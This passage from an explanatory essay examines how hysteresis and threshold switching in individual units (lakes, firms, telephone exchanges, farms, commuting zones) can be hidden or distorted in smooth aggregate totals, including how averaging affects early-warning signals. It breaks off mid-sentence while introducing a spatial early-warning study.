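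### Faster pressure and the case of Lake Erhai

Magnets also respond differently when the driver, here the magnetic field, changes faster. In one experiment, researchers raised the field's rate of change from 0.5 to 62.5 oersted (a unit of magnetic field strength) per second. The magnet reversed sooner, but at a stronger field. For example, a hypothetical magnet might reverse at a field of 100 when the field rises from zero by 1 unit per second. If the field rises ten times as fast, the magnet might not reverse until the field reaches 120, but that takes 12 seconds instead of 100.

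This happens because random heat motion helps domains cross the energy barriers between states, and a fast-changing field leaves less time for this. Dearing and colleagues expect rapid warming to have a similar effect on ecosystems. A collapse would come earlier and at a higher pressure, so people would have to reduce the pressure further to reverse the damage. Acting early should help, because reversing the field before every domain has switched produces a narrower hysteresis loop.

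Dearing and colleagues see both kinds of response in Lake Erhai, a large lake in China. Nutrients degraded it over several decades before a final collapse around 2000. The researchers suggest that the lake's response was soft at first, while different parts of it could still change separately. As the damage spread, fewer distinct parts remained, and the lake eventually responded like a magnet with a single domain.

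This reading is plausible, but a simpler one is also possible. In the single-lake model described at the beginning, turbidity rises by about half before the jump, even though the lake has no separate parts. A slow decline followed by a collapse therefore fits both explanations. Records from different parts of Lake Erhai could help distinguish them, because only the first explanation predicts that some areas shifted much earlier than others.

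### Where the comparison breaks down

The experiments show that one material can change smoothly overall while its parts change abruptly. They cannot show how often this happens in ecosystems.

Magnetic domains obey well-understood physical laws and move towards states of lower energy, but ecologists have no equally general law for a forest. In the laboratory, the applied magnetic field is usually the same throughout the sample, whereas grazing, rainfall and pollution vary from place to place. A domain can also reverse repeatedly, but an ecosystem may permanently lose species or gain new ones that change how it works. Lenton and Williams's point about evolution also applies here.

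Dearing and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems, noting that parts of the Earth system change through very different mechanisms and that there is no simple way to compare the adaptability of the Amazon with that of an ocean current. Calling a system hard or soft also doesn't show how many years it will take to tip. They suggest that farming and other kinds of management make ecosystems harder by reducing the number of distinct parts, so a field of one crop may collapse more abruptly in a drought than the varied vegetation it replaced. This is still a hypothesis, but researchers could test it on neighbouring plots of land, unlike most claims about the whole planet.

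## How do firms that switch suddenly produce smooth economic totals?

Economists can build up an economic total from individual firms because a firm's thresholds follow from its costs. The same approach doesn't work for a forest, where nobody can list the thresholds of every patch. The model economists use also comes from the study of magnets.

### Why a firm enters at one price and leaves at another

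Suppose a firm can make one unit of a product at a running cost of 10. Before it sells anything, it must spend 2 on market research, advertising and distribution. If it later closes, it must pay its workers 2 in severance. It cannot recover either sum, so economists call them sunk costs.

In the simplest version of the model in *Modelling economic hysteresis losses caused by sunk adjustment costs* (Göcke and Matulaityte, 2015), a firm looks only one period ahead. It enters the market when the price exceeds 12, which covers the running cost and the cost of entry, and leaves only when the price drops below 8. At a price of 9, for example, an open firm loses 1 by staying open but would lose 2 by closing. Between 8 and 12, the firm stays as it was, open or closed. This range is the band of inaction, and its width equals the sum of the sunk costs of entry and exit.

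Real firms look further ahead. Göcke (2018), in *Economic Hysteresis with Multiple Inputs*, considers a firm that expects today's price to last for ever and whose only running cost is interest on its capital. If i is the interest rate, K the capital, H the sunk cost of entry and F the sunk cost of exit, the two thresholds are

entry price α = i(K + H)

exit price β = i(K − F)

With an interest rate of 5%, capital of 1,000, an entry cost of 200 and an exit cost of 100, the firm enters at 60 and leaves at 45.

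Uncertainty widens the gap between the entry and exit prices. If the firm knows the price will rise or fall once by ε in the next period, with equal chances, the entry price rises by ε/(1 + 2i) and the exit price falls by the same amount. When ε is 5.5, the firm enters at 65 and leaves at 40. By waiting one period, it can see which way the price moves before spending money it cannot get back.

### Five firms and one price

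Five hypothetical firms have running costs of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, and each has the same sunk costs of 2 to enter and 2 to leave. They enter at prices of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and leave below 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The table shows how many are active as the price rises from 5, and as it falls again from a peak of 15 or 19.

| Price | Rising from 5 | Falling after a peak of 15 | Falling after a peak of 19 |
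|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4 | – | 5 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 13 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 11, one firm is active on the way up, and three are active after a peak of 15. Two are active if the price rises to 15, drops to 9 and then recovers to 11, because the firm that leaves below 10 does not return until the price reaches 14.

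If the price then climbs back to 15, that firm re-enters and the dip to 9 has no further effect. If the price goes on to 19, all five firms are active whatever happened before. The total therefore depends only on the past highs and lows that no later, larger swing has erased.

### The Preisach model

The physicist Ferenc Preisach described this way of adding up two-threshold switches in 1935, in a paper on magnets. For firms, it can be written as

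N(t) = ∬ μ(α, β) R(α, β; t) dα dβ, over all α ≥ β

N is total activity at time t. R is 1 if a firm with entry price α and exit price β is active at that time, and 0 otherwise. The weight μ measures how much activity firms with those two thresholds account for. If N is employment, μ is the number of jobs those firms offer when open.

Mayergoyz and Korman argue in *Economic Hysteresis and Its Mathematical Modeling* (2021) that the model suits economies better than many physical systems. In physics, hysteresis often arises because a system gets stuck in one of many energy states, which has little to do with the model's switches. In an economy, firms do decide whether to hire or fire, buy or sell.

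The integral is easiest to follow on a diagram that plots each firm as a point, with its exit price on the horizontal axis and its entry price on the vertical axis. All the points lie on or above the diagonal, because no firm's exit price is higher than its entry price. As the price rises, a horizontal line moves up the diagram, and every firm below it becomes active. As the price falls, a vertical line moves left, and every firm to the right of it closes. After several reversals, the border between active and inactive firms looks like a staircase, and its corners mark the past highs and lows that still affect which firms are active.

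With many different firms, the total moves along smooth curves, or branches, and starts a new branch each time the price changes direction. Suppose firms are spread evenly over the part of the diagram where both prices lie between 0 and 100. Mota and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Play-Hysteresis in the Joint Dynamics of Employment and Investment*, note that the branches are then quadratic. When the price rises from 0 to p, the active share is (p/100)². When it then falls from a peak of M to p, the share drops by ((M − p)/100)².

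A price rise from 70 to 80 therefore takes the active share from 49% to 64%, but a fall back to 70 lowers it only to 63%. The share drops faster as the price keeps falling, and at a price of 40 it is 48%, compared with 16% when the price was rising.

In the earlier example of 1,000 units, every unit had a gap of 20 between its two thresholds, so no unit switched after a reversal until the driver had moved back by 20. Here the gaps range from 0 to 100, so the total responds to even the smallest reversal, and a brief change can have a lasting effect. If the price rises from 0 to 40, goes briefly to 50 and returns to 40, the active share ends at 24%, compared with 16% if the price had stayed at 40. A single firm would ignore any movement inside its band of inaction. The total can therefore be smoother than any of its parts and depend on more of the past.

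### What brings the jumps back

As with the lakes, the total is smooth only because the firms differ. Göcke points out that a market of identical firms switches suddenly, just as a single firm does.

Belke and Göcke (2001), in *Real Options Effects on Employment*, modelled exporters who hire and fire as the exchange rate moves. Uncertainty widens every firm's band of inaction, so total employment responds weakly at first when the exchange rate turns. Once the change is large enough, hiring or firing comes in a spurt. In the example with evenly spread firms, if every band were at least 10 points wide, no firm would close during the first 10 points of any fall in price.

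Total output can return smoothly to its starting point and still hide large losses. Each firm that entered and then left has wasted the sunk costs of both entry and exit. Göcke and Matulaityte find that these losses grow with the cube of the price swing, so a swing twice as large wastes eight times as much. A larger swing makes more firms enter and leave, including firms with higher sunk costs.

### Does the model describe real firms?

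Cross, Grinfeld and Lamba (2024), in *A Rate-Dependent Probabilistic Model of Hysteresis*, criticise three assumptions of the Preisach model, although Cross had helped to introduce it to economics. The model assumes that firms have perfectly rigid thresholds, but real firms do not. Only the highs and lows of the price matter in the model, but the speed of a price change should matter too. The model also takes the price as given, although firms that enter a market add to supply and push the price down.

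In their alternative, a firm has some chance of switching at any price, and the chance is smallest in the middle of the range. If the price stays constant for long enough, the average firm's activity settles at the same level whatever happened before. This may take a very long time, so the past still matters in practice, but its effect eventually fades, unlike in the Preisach model, where it is permanent.

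The weight μ is also hard to measure. Physicists can measure it by repeatedly reversing the field around a magnet, but nobody can do the equivalent to an economy. Mayergoyz and Korman add that μ changes as an economy develops.

Most tests therefore use a simpler approximation called the play model, after the slack in a steering wheel. In this model, employment can respond weakly to small changes in demand and more strongly once a change exceeds a certain size. Researchers count the extra response to large changes as hysteresis if it is clearly above zero. Mota and Vasconcelos apply this method to Portuguese employment and investment between 2000 and 2019, choosing the amount of slack that fits the data best. Searching for the best fit can produce an extra response by chance, so the statistical test has to allow for that.

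The most detailed evidence also comes from Portugal. Mota (2011), in *Weak and Strong Hysteresis in the Dynamics of Labor Demand*, studied eleven years of monthly records from manufacturing firms and compared the results with national totals from other countries. Individual firms showed strong signs of inertia, partly because they changed their workers' hours instead of hiring or firing. The signs of hysteresis were weaker in the total but still present, and they were clearer for small firms than for large ones. Mota and Vasconcelos (2012), in *Nonconvex adjustment costs, hysteresis, and the macrodynamics of employment*, report the same two results using the Preisach model, but the two studies share an author, so this is not independent confirmation.

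Large firms may differ from small ones because they can often shrink without paying anyone to leave, by not replacing people who resign. If so, national totals would hide more hysteresis in countries where small firms provide most of the jobs. Sectors may also differ. *Hysteresis in the Dynamics of Employment by Activity Sector* argues that researchers had not studied these differences enough, even though the COVID-19 pandemic affected some sectors far more than others.

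Frydrych (2026), in *Worker Utility as Hysteresis*, analysed 36,891 individual decisions to accept or reject offers of short-term work on a Polish platform. The acceptance rate fell more with cuts in pay than it rose with equal increases. Frydrych considers this consistent with the Preisach model but says only an experiment with randomly varied pay could establish the cause.

This result supports the Preisach model less than it seems to. About 84% of the offers were accepted, so pay rises could increase the acceptance rate less than cuts could lower it. The model also doesn't predict that cuts always matter more. In the example with evenly spread firms, a rise had a large effect and the fall that followed had a small one. After a long decline, a fall would have the large effect and the rise that followed would have the small one.

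### The dispute over lumpy investment

A long dispute about investment centres on the missing feedback from firms to prices. Plants tend to invest in bursts, which economists call lumpy investment. The usual explanation is a fixed cost. Closing a production line to install machines costs about the same for one machine as for ten, so a plant waits until it needs several.

In 1999 Ricardo Caballero and Eduardo Engel argued that these bursts affect the national total. A large shock can push many plants past the point where investing is worth the fixed cost, so they invest at the same time. National investment would therefore respond more strongly to a shock when more plants were already close to that point.

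Julia Thomas disagreed in 2002, and critics replied that the early models on her side did not match how real plants behave. Khan and Thomas (2008), in *Idiosyncratic Shocks and the Role of Nonconvexities in Plant and Aggregate Investment Dynamics*, answered with a more realistic model, in which each plant has its own ups and downs in productivity and can make small investments without paying the fixed cost. The model had to fit American data, given in their 2007 working paper, which show that in an average year 8% of plants hardly change their capital, while roughly 20% change it by more than a fifth.

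When wages and interest rates were held constant in the model, firms' bursts of investment skewed the distribution of national investment rates, producing many small values and a few very large ones. The distribution was about three times as skewed as in a version without fixed costs, and its excess kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, was more than fifteen times as high. Both effects vanished when wages and interest rates could adjust.

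Economic totals stay smooth because an investment boom needs resources. If many plants want new machines at once, people must consume less or work more, and they will do so only if interest rates or wages rise. Higher rates and wages reduce the capital each plant wants, so fewer plants find it worth paying the fixed cost of investing, and the rest postpone their investment.

Each plant that invests makes the others slightly less likely to invest, which is negative coupling in the terms used for riots and magnets. The formula for coupled units still applies, and with thresholds that have a standard deviation of 10, a K of −40 lowers the steepest slope of the total from 4 percentage points to about 1.5.

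Actual US investment rates looked much more like the version with flexible prices. Over 52 years, their skewness was 0.008 and their excess kurtosis was −0.715 (both are 0 in a normal distribution). But Khan and Thomas warn that half a century of annual data is too short to measure these statistics well. They simulated a rival model whose true skewness was 0.315, and about a quarter of its 50-year stretches had a skewness of 0.008 or less.

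### The case that the bursts matter

Bachmann, Caballero and Engel (2013) presented the rival model in *Aggregate Implications of Lumpy Investment*. They argue that skewness and kurtosis are weak tests, and instead measure how strongly investment reacts to a shock at different points in the business cycle. In American data from 1960 to 2005, the immediate response was about 50% larger at the 2000 peak than in the 1961 trough.

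In their model, this happens because plants' distance from their investment thresholds changes over the cycle. After several good years, many plants have less capital than they would like and are close to investing, so a further shock leads many of them to invest. After a slump, many have more capital than they need, and even good news has little effect. In a model without fixed costs, the response hardly changes over the cycle.

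Larger shocks in good years could produce the same pattern, so Bachmann and colleagues ran the same test on productivity, which drives investment in their model, and found no similar pattern. The investment pattern was also stronger for buildings than for equipment, as one would expect if fixed costs matter more for buildings.

They also explain why the two sides reached different conclusions. Fixed costs and price changes both dampen swings in investment, and in the model either one alone could produce most of the dampening. The standard deviation of the quarterly investment rate is 4.25 percentage points with neither, 0.40 with fixed costs alone, 0.36 with price changes alone, and 0.23 with both. A smooth national total is therefore evidence that something dampens investment, but it can't be used to tell whether the cause is fixed costs or price changes.

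Bachmann and colleagues looked at individual industries to separate the effects of price changes and fixed costs. A boom in one small industry barely affects national interest rates, so price changes can do little to dampen it. If investment within industries is still steady, fixed costs are the likely reason. The table compares the standard deviation of annual investment rates, in percentage points, at the two levels.

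| | Single industries | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| American data | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Bachmann and colleagues' model | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| The same model without fixed costs | 18.39 | 0.98 |
| Khan and Thomas's model | 44.01 | 1.00 |

All three models fit the national figure almost perfectly, but two of them imply within-industry swings that are 11 and 27 times too large.

This comparison counts against the earlier model, but it does not confirm the later one, because Bachmann and colleagues set the size of the fixed costs to make their model match the industry data. Khan and Thomas had not designed theirs to describe industries, and their critics calculated the figure of 44.01. Without further changes, the later model explained only a little over 60% of the variation in how strongly investment responds. To explain the rest, Bachmann and colleagues assumed that plants must do some maintenance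 to keep running, and they used the national data to decide how much.

Khan and Thomas's argument depends on interest rates rising enough in a boom to discourage plants from investing. Thomas Winberry tested this in *Lumpy Investment, Business Cycles, and Stimulus Policy* (2021) by building a model of lumpy investment that reproduces the movements of real interest rates in the United States, which do not rise in booms as the standard model implies. With these interest rates, national investment in the model again responded more strongly in expansions than in recessions, because more firms were close to investing. This result favours Caballero and Engel's view, but leaves open how large the effect would be in an economy where interest rates behave differently.

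## Which local collapses have national totals hidden?

The dispute over lumpy investment rests largely on models. Researchers have studied three episodes in American economic history place by place, which allows a more direct comparison.

### Telephone exchanges

In the early twentieth century, most American telephone callers spoke first to an operator, usually a young woman, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers dial the number themselves. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began introducing it in 1919. A city's changeover, known as a cutover, took two or three years to prepare but only a few minutes to carry out.

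Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these cutovers from company records and about 26,000 newspaper pages, then matched them to the censuses of 1910 to 1940. They focused on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. They compared changes in those cities with changes over the same years in cities of similar size that still had manual service.

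Employment trends in the cities were similar before the switch, so the comparison is probably not distorted by AT&T choosing cities where young women's work was already changing. Some of the timing also looks accidental. Lawrence and Lowell, two similar manufacturing towns in Massachusetts about 10 miles apart, switched in 1924 and 1939 respectively.

After a cutover, the number of young operators in a city immediately fell by 50–80%. "Young operators" here means white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mainly hired. The national census counts, shown in thousands in the table, look very different.

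| Operators | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone industry, young | 52 | 92 | 108 | 42 |
| Telephone industry, all others | 21 | 42 | 74 | 110 |
| Other industries | 2 | 6 | 23 | 41 |
| Total | 75 | 140 | 205 | 194 |

By 1930, 32% of AT&T's telephones had dial service, yet the total number of operators had grown by 46% in ten years. By 1940 the dial share was 60%, and the total had fallen by only 5%. Demand for calls was growing, and hotels, hospitals and large firms were hiring operators for their own switchboards. Telephone companies still needed experienced women for long-distance calls and enquiries.

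Splitting the national total by age shows that the number of young operators fell by 61% during the 1930s, but cutovers don't explain all of this fall. In towns of 2,000 to 5,000 people, few of which had switched, the share of working 16- to 20-year-olds in the same group who were operators still fell from 4.0% to 1.9%, perhaps because telephone companies hired less during the Depression. In cities of more than 200,000, the share fell from 4.8% to 1.0%. Only a comparison between cities with and without cutovers can separate the effect of the machines from changes that happened everywhere.

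### Why the cities switched at different times

Cities automated their telephone exchanges at widely different dates mainly because they differed in size. Each new subscriber adds a possible connection to every existing one, so a network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately expensive in large cities, as Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). A city's size largely determined how good automatic equipment had to be before it was worth installing, and as the equipment improved, it began to pay in smaller and smaller cities.

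| Rank of city by size | Share at least partly mechanised by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

This is an independent test of the threshold model, like the earlier comparison of reapers with farm sizes. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation in whether and when cities switched by 1940. The pattern also applies only to AT&T. Small independent companies had used automatic exchanges in rural areas since the 1890s, partly because small switchboards were hard to staff around the clock.

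AT&T closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. Price's *Goodbye, Operator* (2019) gives a separate series of national figures, in which the number of operators rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 in the middle of the century, three decades after the first cutovers. It was below 250,000 by 1960, and by 1984 only 40,000 operators were left. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker had thought the decline in operators' relative importance might be nearly over, because she did not expect machines to handle the more complicated calls.

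### What happened to the operators

Most women changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to trace from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators for ten years each, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

A cutover made an operator about 8 percentage points less likely to hold the same kind of job a decade later, a drop of roughly a third from the expected rate. This is much smaller than the 50–80% fall in young operators' jobs because most of these women would have left anyway, with turnover as high as 40% a year. Women over 25 lost more and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still worked, a cutover raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

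Women who reached working age after a cutover fared better. The share of 16- to 25-year-olds working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the group's overall employment rate hardly changed (an estimated rise of 0.03 points), as more of them became secretaries or restaurant workers instead. The employment estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, so it can't quite rule out a fall as large as the loss of operating jobs. In cities that the Depression hit hardest, employment did decline after a cutover.

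The collapse would therefore have been almost as hard to see in a city's overall employment rate as it was in the national count of operators. It was visible only in data broken down by both city and occupation, and it was clearest among the young.

A cutover to automatic switching was more like a regime shift than most technological changes are. Besides connecting calls, operators monitored them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. The telephones, directories and numbering system were all designed for a service in which an operator answered. This dependence on operators helped keep manual service in place long after automatic switching was invented. After a cutover, new equipment, dial telephones and retrained customers supported the automatic system in the same way.

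These sunk costs make hysteresis likely, since wages would probably have had to fall far below their earlier level before a company went back to manual switching. But the equipment kept improving, so the driver never reversed and nobody could observe a return threshold. A cutover was also planned, unlike the collapse of a lake.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn comes from seed that breeders produce by crossing selected lines of the plant. It yields more than the older open-pollinated varieties, which farmers could grow from their own saved seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why some parts of the United States adopted it much earlier and faster than others. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrids in each state, and in the smaller crop reporting districts:

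P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, and b is the slope. a sets the date when adoption gets under way, which Griliches called the origin. Adoption takes about 4.4/b years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

When an area began planting hybrids depended mainly on supply. A hybrid that did well in one area could do badly in another, so breeders had to develop suitable ones for each region, and seed companies had to start selling there. Griliches explained the delays by how profitable it was for seed companies to enter each market. Farmers in late states may have been just as willing to switch as those in early states but had no suitable seed to buy. Land without hybrids looks the same in the national total whether farmers lacked suitable seed or were reluctant to plant it.

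In *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* (1960), Griliches attributes slopes and ceilings more to the farmers, who switched faster and more completely where hybrids raised their profits most. He later noted that hybrids' yields rose over time relative to those of older varieties and that the price of the seed fell, so switching became steadily more profitable.

The national curve is the average of the state curves, weighted by corn acreage, so different starting dates flatten it. Suppose every state in a hypothetical country takes 5 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and the midpoints of the state curves have a standard deviation of 4 years. The country then takes between 11 and 12 years to make the same change. At its fastest, adoption grows by about 22 percentage points a year in a single state, but only about 9 points a year nationally.

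A national ceiling can also hide local differences. If national adoption levels off at 90%, a seed company would need to know whether every state stopped at 90% or a tenth of the land is in places where hybrids are unprofitable.

State data show the different starting dates but no jump. Griliches found an S-shaped curve almost everywhere, with the fastest growth near the midpoint. A state contains thousands of farms, so only records from individual farms could show whether each farmer switched all their land in one season or tried a few acres first.

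Farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly, but there is little reason to call this a regime shift. It required no dramatic change in farming practice, as Feigenbaum and Gross note in their study of AT&T. Farmers could also reconsider each spring, because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less and they had to buy new seed every year. Returning to older varieties might have become harder once those were scarce, but hybrids kept getting more profitable and few farmers had a reason to switch back.

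The shape of the adoption curve would not have settled this question. Griliches found the same S-shape for combines, corn pickers and balers as for seed, even though these machines are expensive and last for years, so their sunk costs are much larger and hysteresis should be stronger.

### Imports from China

Chinese exports to the United States began to grow faster in the 1990s. They had their greatest effect after the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) reports that communities that relied on manufacturing industries such as textiles and furniture faced the most pressure.

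The same three economists had measured the local effects by dividing the country into commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and the growth of Chinese imports in each industry. A zone with many furniture factories, for example, was much more exposed than one that depended on hospitals and universities. American demand can also raise imports, so they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity.

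Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, followed the zones until 2019. The growth in import competition levelled off in 2010, but nine years later the more exposed zones still had lower manufacturing employment, overall employment and income per person. Over the whole period, import competition reduced manufacturing employment by an estimated 1.54% of the population, or 55% of the observed decline. The total decline was therefore about 2.8 percentage points, an average of 0.15 points a year.

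The national decline of only 0.15 points a year concealed unequal local changes. A map by Autor and colleagues shows that between 2000 and 2019, changes in the overall employment rate across commuting zones ranged from about 7 points below the average to 8 points above it. Imports explain only part of this range. The zones with the largest declines included many former manufacturing regions.

In her comment on the study, Bertrand (2021, *Comments and Discussion*) notes that people generally did not move to places with more jobs, although economists had expected them to. Few found other work locally either. Autor and colleagues find that about 86% of the net loss in manufacturing jobs appeared as a fall in overall employment. In the telephone case, by contrast, other local jobs made up for most of the loss among later cohorts. Office work was growing quickly at the time of the cutovers, and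 telephone operating was only about 2% of young women's jobs, whereas a factory town may have had few other large employers.

### From local effects to a national one

The main objection to the national estimate of 1.54 points is that the method measures differences between zones. An effect that all zones share, such as cheaper goods in the shops, cancels out of the comparison. Suppose half the population lives in exposed zones and half in unexposed ones, and employment falls by 3 points more in the exposed zones. Very different national effects are consistent with this result:

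| Effect on exposed zones | Effect on unexposed zones | National effect |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| −4 | −1 | −2.5 |

The first row assumes that the unexposed zones are unaffected. In the second, they gain, perhaps because their firms can buy cheaper parts. In the third, they lose, because people who lost their jobs elsewhere buy less from them. These spillovers are a form of coupling between zones, which can be positive or negative. The conference draft of *On the Persistence of the China Shock* acknowledges that its main method treats each zone as a small, separate economy, and discusses spillovers between regions and industries.

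AEI, an American think tank, argues that many people have misunderstood this research, partly because of questionable claims about it. One such mistake would be to read a difference between zones as a count of jobs lost nationwide. The objection is much weaker against the local findings, because a benefit shared by all zones cannot explain why exposed zones did so much worse than others.

To judge whether those zones became poorer in absolute terms, Autor and colleagues added estimates of the shared gains to consumers from trade with China. Even with high estimates of those gains, average real income appears to have fallen in a substantial fraction of zones. They also found much larger differences in income between zones than standard trade models predict. Those models may understate how hard it is for people to change jobs or move, or the exposed zones may have had other problems whose effects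 the comparison did not fully remove.

The lasting damage does not meet the definition of hysteresis used for lakes and firms, though it looks similar. Import competition stopped growing in 2010 but did not return to its earlier level, so a zone whose economy depended only on the current level of competition would also have stayed depressed. The data do show that people adjusted very slowly, even after competition levelled off. Autor and colleagues found similar effects, though of a different size, where coal mining had declined since the 1980s, so slow recovery is not unique to Chinese imports.

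Jobs would plausibly not return even if imports fell back to their 2000 level, because factories have closed and their workers have scattered. Testing this would require a large, lasting fall in import competition and data from the same commuting zones before and after it.

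## What happens to early-warning signals when data are averaged?

A unit's variance and autocorrelation may rise before it switches, so these early-warning signals might reveal a local collapse that doesn't show in a national total. But most long records are totals or averages over many units, and averaging can hide a real signal or create a false one.

### How averaging dilutes a signal

Close to its resting point, a unit behaves approximately as

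dx/dt = −λx + random shocks of strength σ

Here x is the distance from the resting point and λ is the recovery rate, which falls to zero at a fold. In a short time dt, the shocks add σ² dt to the variance of x, while recovery removes 2λ dt times the variance. These balance when

variance = σ²/(2λ)

After a time T, a fraction e^(−λT) of any displacement remains, and the shocks that arrive in the meantime are unrelated to it, so the autocorrelation at lag T is e^(−λT).

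Now average N such units that receive independent shocks. Each unit contributes 1/N of its value, and so 1/N² of its variance, and the variances of independent units add up:

variance of the average = (1/N²) × Σ σ²/(2λᵢ)

The covariance between the average now and the average a time T later is the same sum with each term multiplied by e^(−λᵢT). Dividing it by the variance gives the autocorrelation of the average, which is the mean of the units' own autocorrelations weighted by their variances.

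Suppose 100 equal units all have a recovery rate of 1 per month and a variance of 1. If one of them approaches its threshold and its recovery rate falls to 0.05, its variance rises twentyfold and its month-to-month autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.95. But the sum of the variances rises only from 100 to 119, so the variance of the average rises by 19%. The autocorrelation of the average rises from 0.37 to 0.47. With 1,000 units, the variance of the average rises by only 1.9%.

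A 19% rise is hard to distinguish from chance. If someone estimates the variance of this average in two separate periods of n months, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 2.3/√n times the variance. For a 19% rise to reach two standard errors, each period must last nearly 50 years. With 1,000 units, each period must last nearly 5,000 years. By contrast, five years of monthly data on the slow unit alone would typically show about a tenfold rise.

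How much a signal is diluted also depends on the unit's size. If unit i has weight wᵢ in the average, its variance is multiplied by wᵢ². In the earlier example of one large unit with 20% of the weight and 999 small ones, the large unit supplies about 98% of the total's variance. The total's variance rises almost twentyfold if the large unit slows in the same way, but by only 0.03% if one of the small units does.

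The trend in the average's variance also depends on how far apart the units' thresholds are. If all 100 units have the same threshold, they slow down together, and the variance of the average rises twentyfold, as each unit's does. If their thresholds are far apart, the average's variance may show no trend. In the imaginary region where one lake turns murky each year, a few lakes are always close to their thresholds, so they add about the same amount to the total's variance every year. An average therefore gives better warning of a jump in the total than of jumps in individual units.

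### Shocks that reach every unit

Real units also share shocks, such as a hot summer or a recession. Independent shocks largely cancel out in an average, but shared ones do not. If shared shocks cause a tenth of each healthy unit's variance, they cause 92% of the variance in an average of 100 such units. The table shows how the average changes when one of its units slows from 1 to 0.05.

| Units in the average | Rise in variance, independent shocks | Monthly autocorrelation, independent shocks | Rise in variance, one-tenth shared |
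|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900% | 0.95 | 1,900% |
| 10 | 190% | 0.77 | 109% |
| 100 | 19% | 0.47 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.38 | 0.2% |

Shared shocks can also cause a false alarm. If they become 10% larger, the variance of an average of 100 units rises by 19%, as much as it rose because of the slow unit when all shocks were independent. Autocorrelation can help distinguish larger shocks from a slow unit, because larger shocks do not change it. But autocorrelation also rises if shocks such as droughts last longer.

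Subtracting the overall average from each unit's data removes most of the shared shocks, but this requires data on the separate units, not just their average.

### Averaging over time

Some records also average over time. A slice of lake sediment, for example, may contain material from several years. *What is the robustness of early warning signals to temporal aggregation?* (2015) tested the effect on 200 simulated records of a harvested population approaching a fold. The standard deviation still rose clearly when each data point was the average of ten successive values, but the rise in autocorrelation was significant only for averages of up to two. With shocks three times as strong, the rise in standard deviation was still detectable for averages of up to five, but the rise in autocorrelation was detectable only without averaging.

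This makes variance look like the safer signal for coarse records, but the comparison is partly unfair to autocorrelation because each estimate used a block of only 30 values. Averaging ten at a time left three values, too few to estimate a correlation. Longer records might allow more averaging.

### Why an average can look slow to recover

Averaging can also produce a false warning. The slowest units have the largest variance, so they dominate the autocorrelation of the average, even if they are naturally slow and far from a threshold.

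In a hypothetical set of 100 lakes, 90 have a month-to-month autocorrelation of 0.5. The other ten are deep lakes that exchange their water slowly, and they have an autocorrelation of 0.98. If all the lakes receive independent shocks of the same size, the ten deep lakes supply 68% of the variance of the average. The average then has an autocorrelation of 0.83 after one month and 0.45 after 20 months, while the autocorrelation of each of the other 90 lakes falls to about 0.000001 after 20 months. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the typical lake barely recovers from disturbances.

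The economist Clive Granger showed in 1980, in *Long Memory Relationships and the Aggregation of Dynamic Models*, how far this effect can go. An average of many simple units can have "long memory", meaning that its autocorrelation fades more slowly than that of any single unit. Haldrup and Vera Valdés (2017), in *Long Memory, Fractional Integration, and Cross-Sectional Aggregation*, set out his model. Each unit keeps a fixed fraction α of its last value and adds a new shock:

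xₜ = α xₜ₋₁ + shock

The fraction α differs between units and can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The autocorrelation of the average at long lags depends on how many units have an α close to 1. If the density of α near 1 is proportional to (1 − α)^(q−1), with q between 1 and 2, the autocorrelation at a long lag k is proportional to k^(1−q). When q is 1.5, this autocorrelation halves each time the lag quadruples. A single unit's autocorrelation halves each time the lag increases by a fixed number of periods, so it soon becomes far smaller than that of the average.

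In simulations, Haldrup and Vera Valdés found that the average has the memory that the theory predicts only if the number of units is rather large. In *Aggregation in Large Dynamic Panels*, Pesaran and Chudik (2011) derive conditions under which Granger's result holds even if the units influence one another and share shocks.

Autocorrelation is an early-warning signal only when it rises, but a change in the mix of units can make it rise. If a monitoring agency replaces ten of the 90 ordinary lakes with deep ones, the variance of the average rises by 64% and its autocorrelation rises from 0.83 to 0.90. Both increases would look like signs of an approaching threshold, although no individual lake has changed.

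### Comparing places instead of waiting

With satellite images, researchers can use the local detail that averaging discards. They can compare many places at one moment instead of tracking one place's fluctuations for years. If the places are alike and mostly independent, the variance between them should rise near a threshold for the same reason that each place's variance over time does.

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*, tested when each approach works. They began with a single unit that has a fold:

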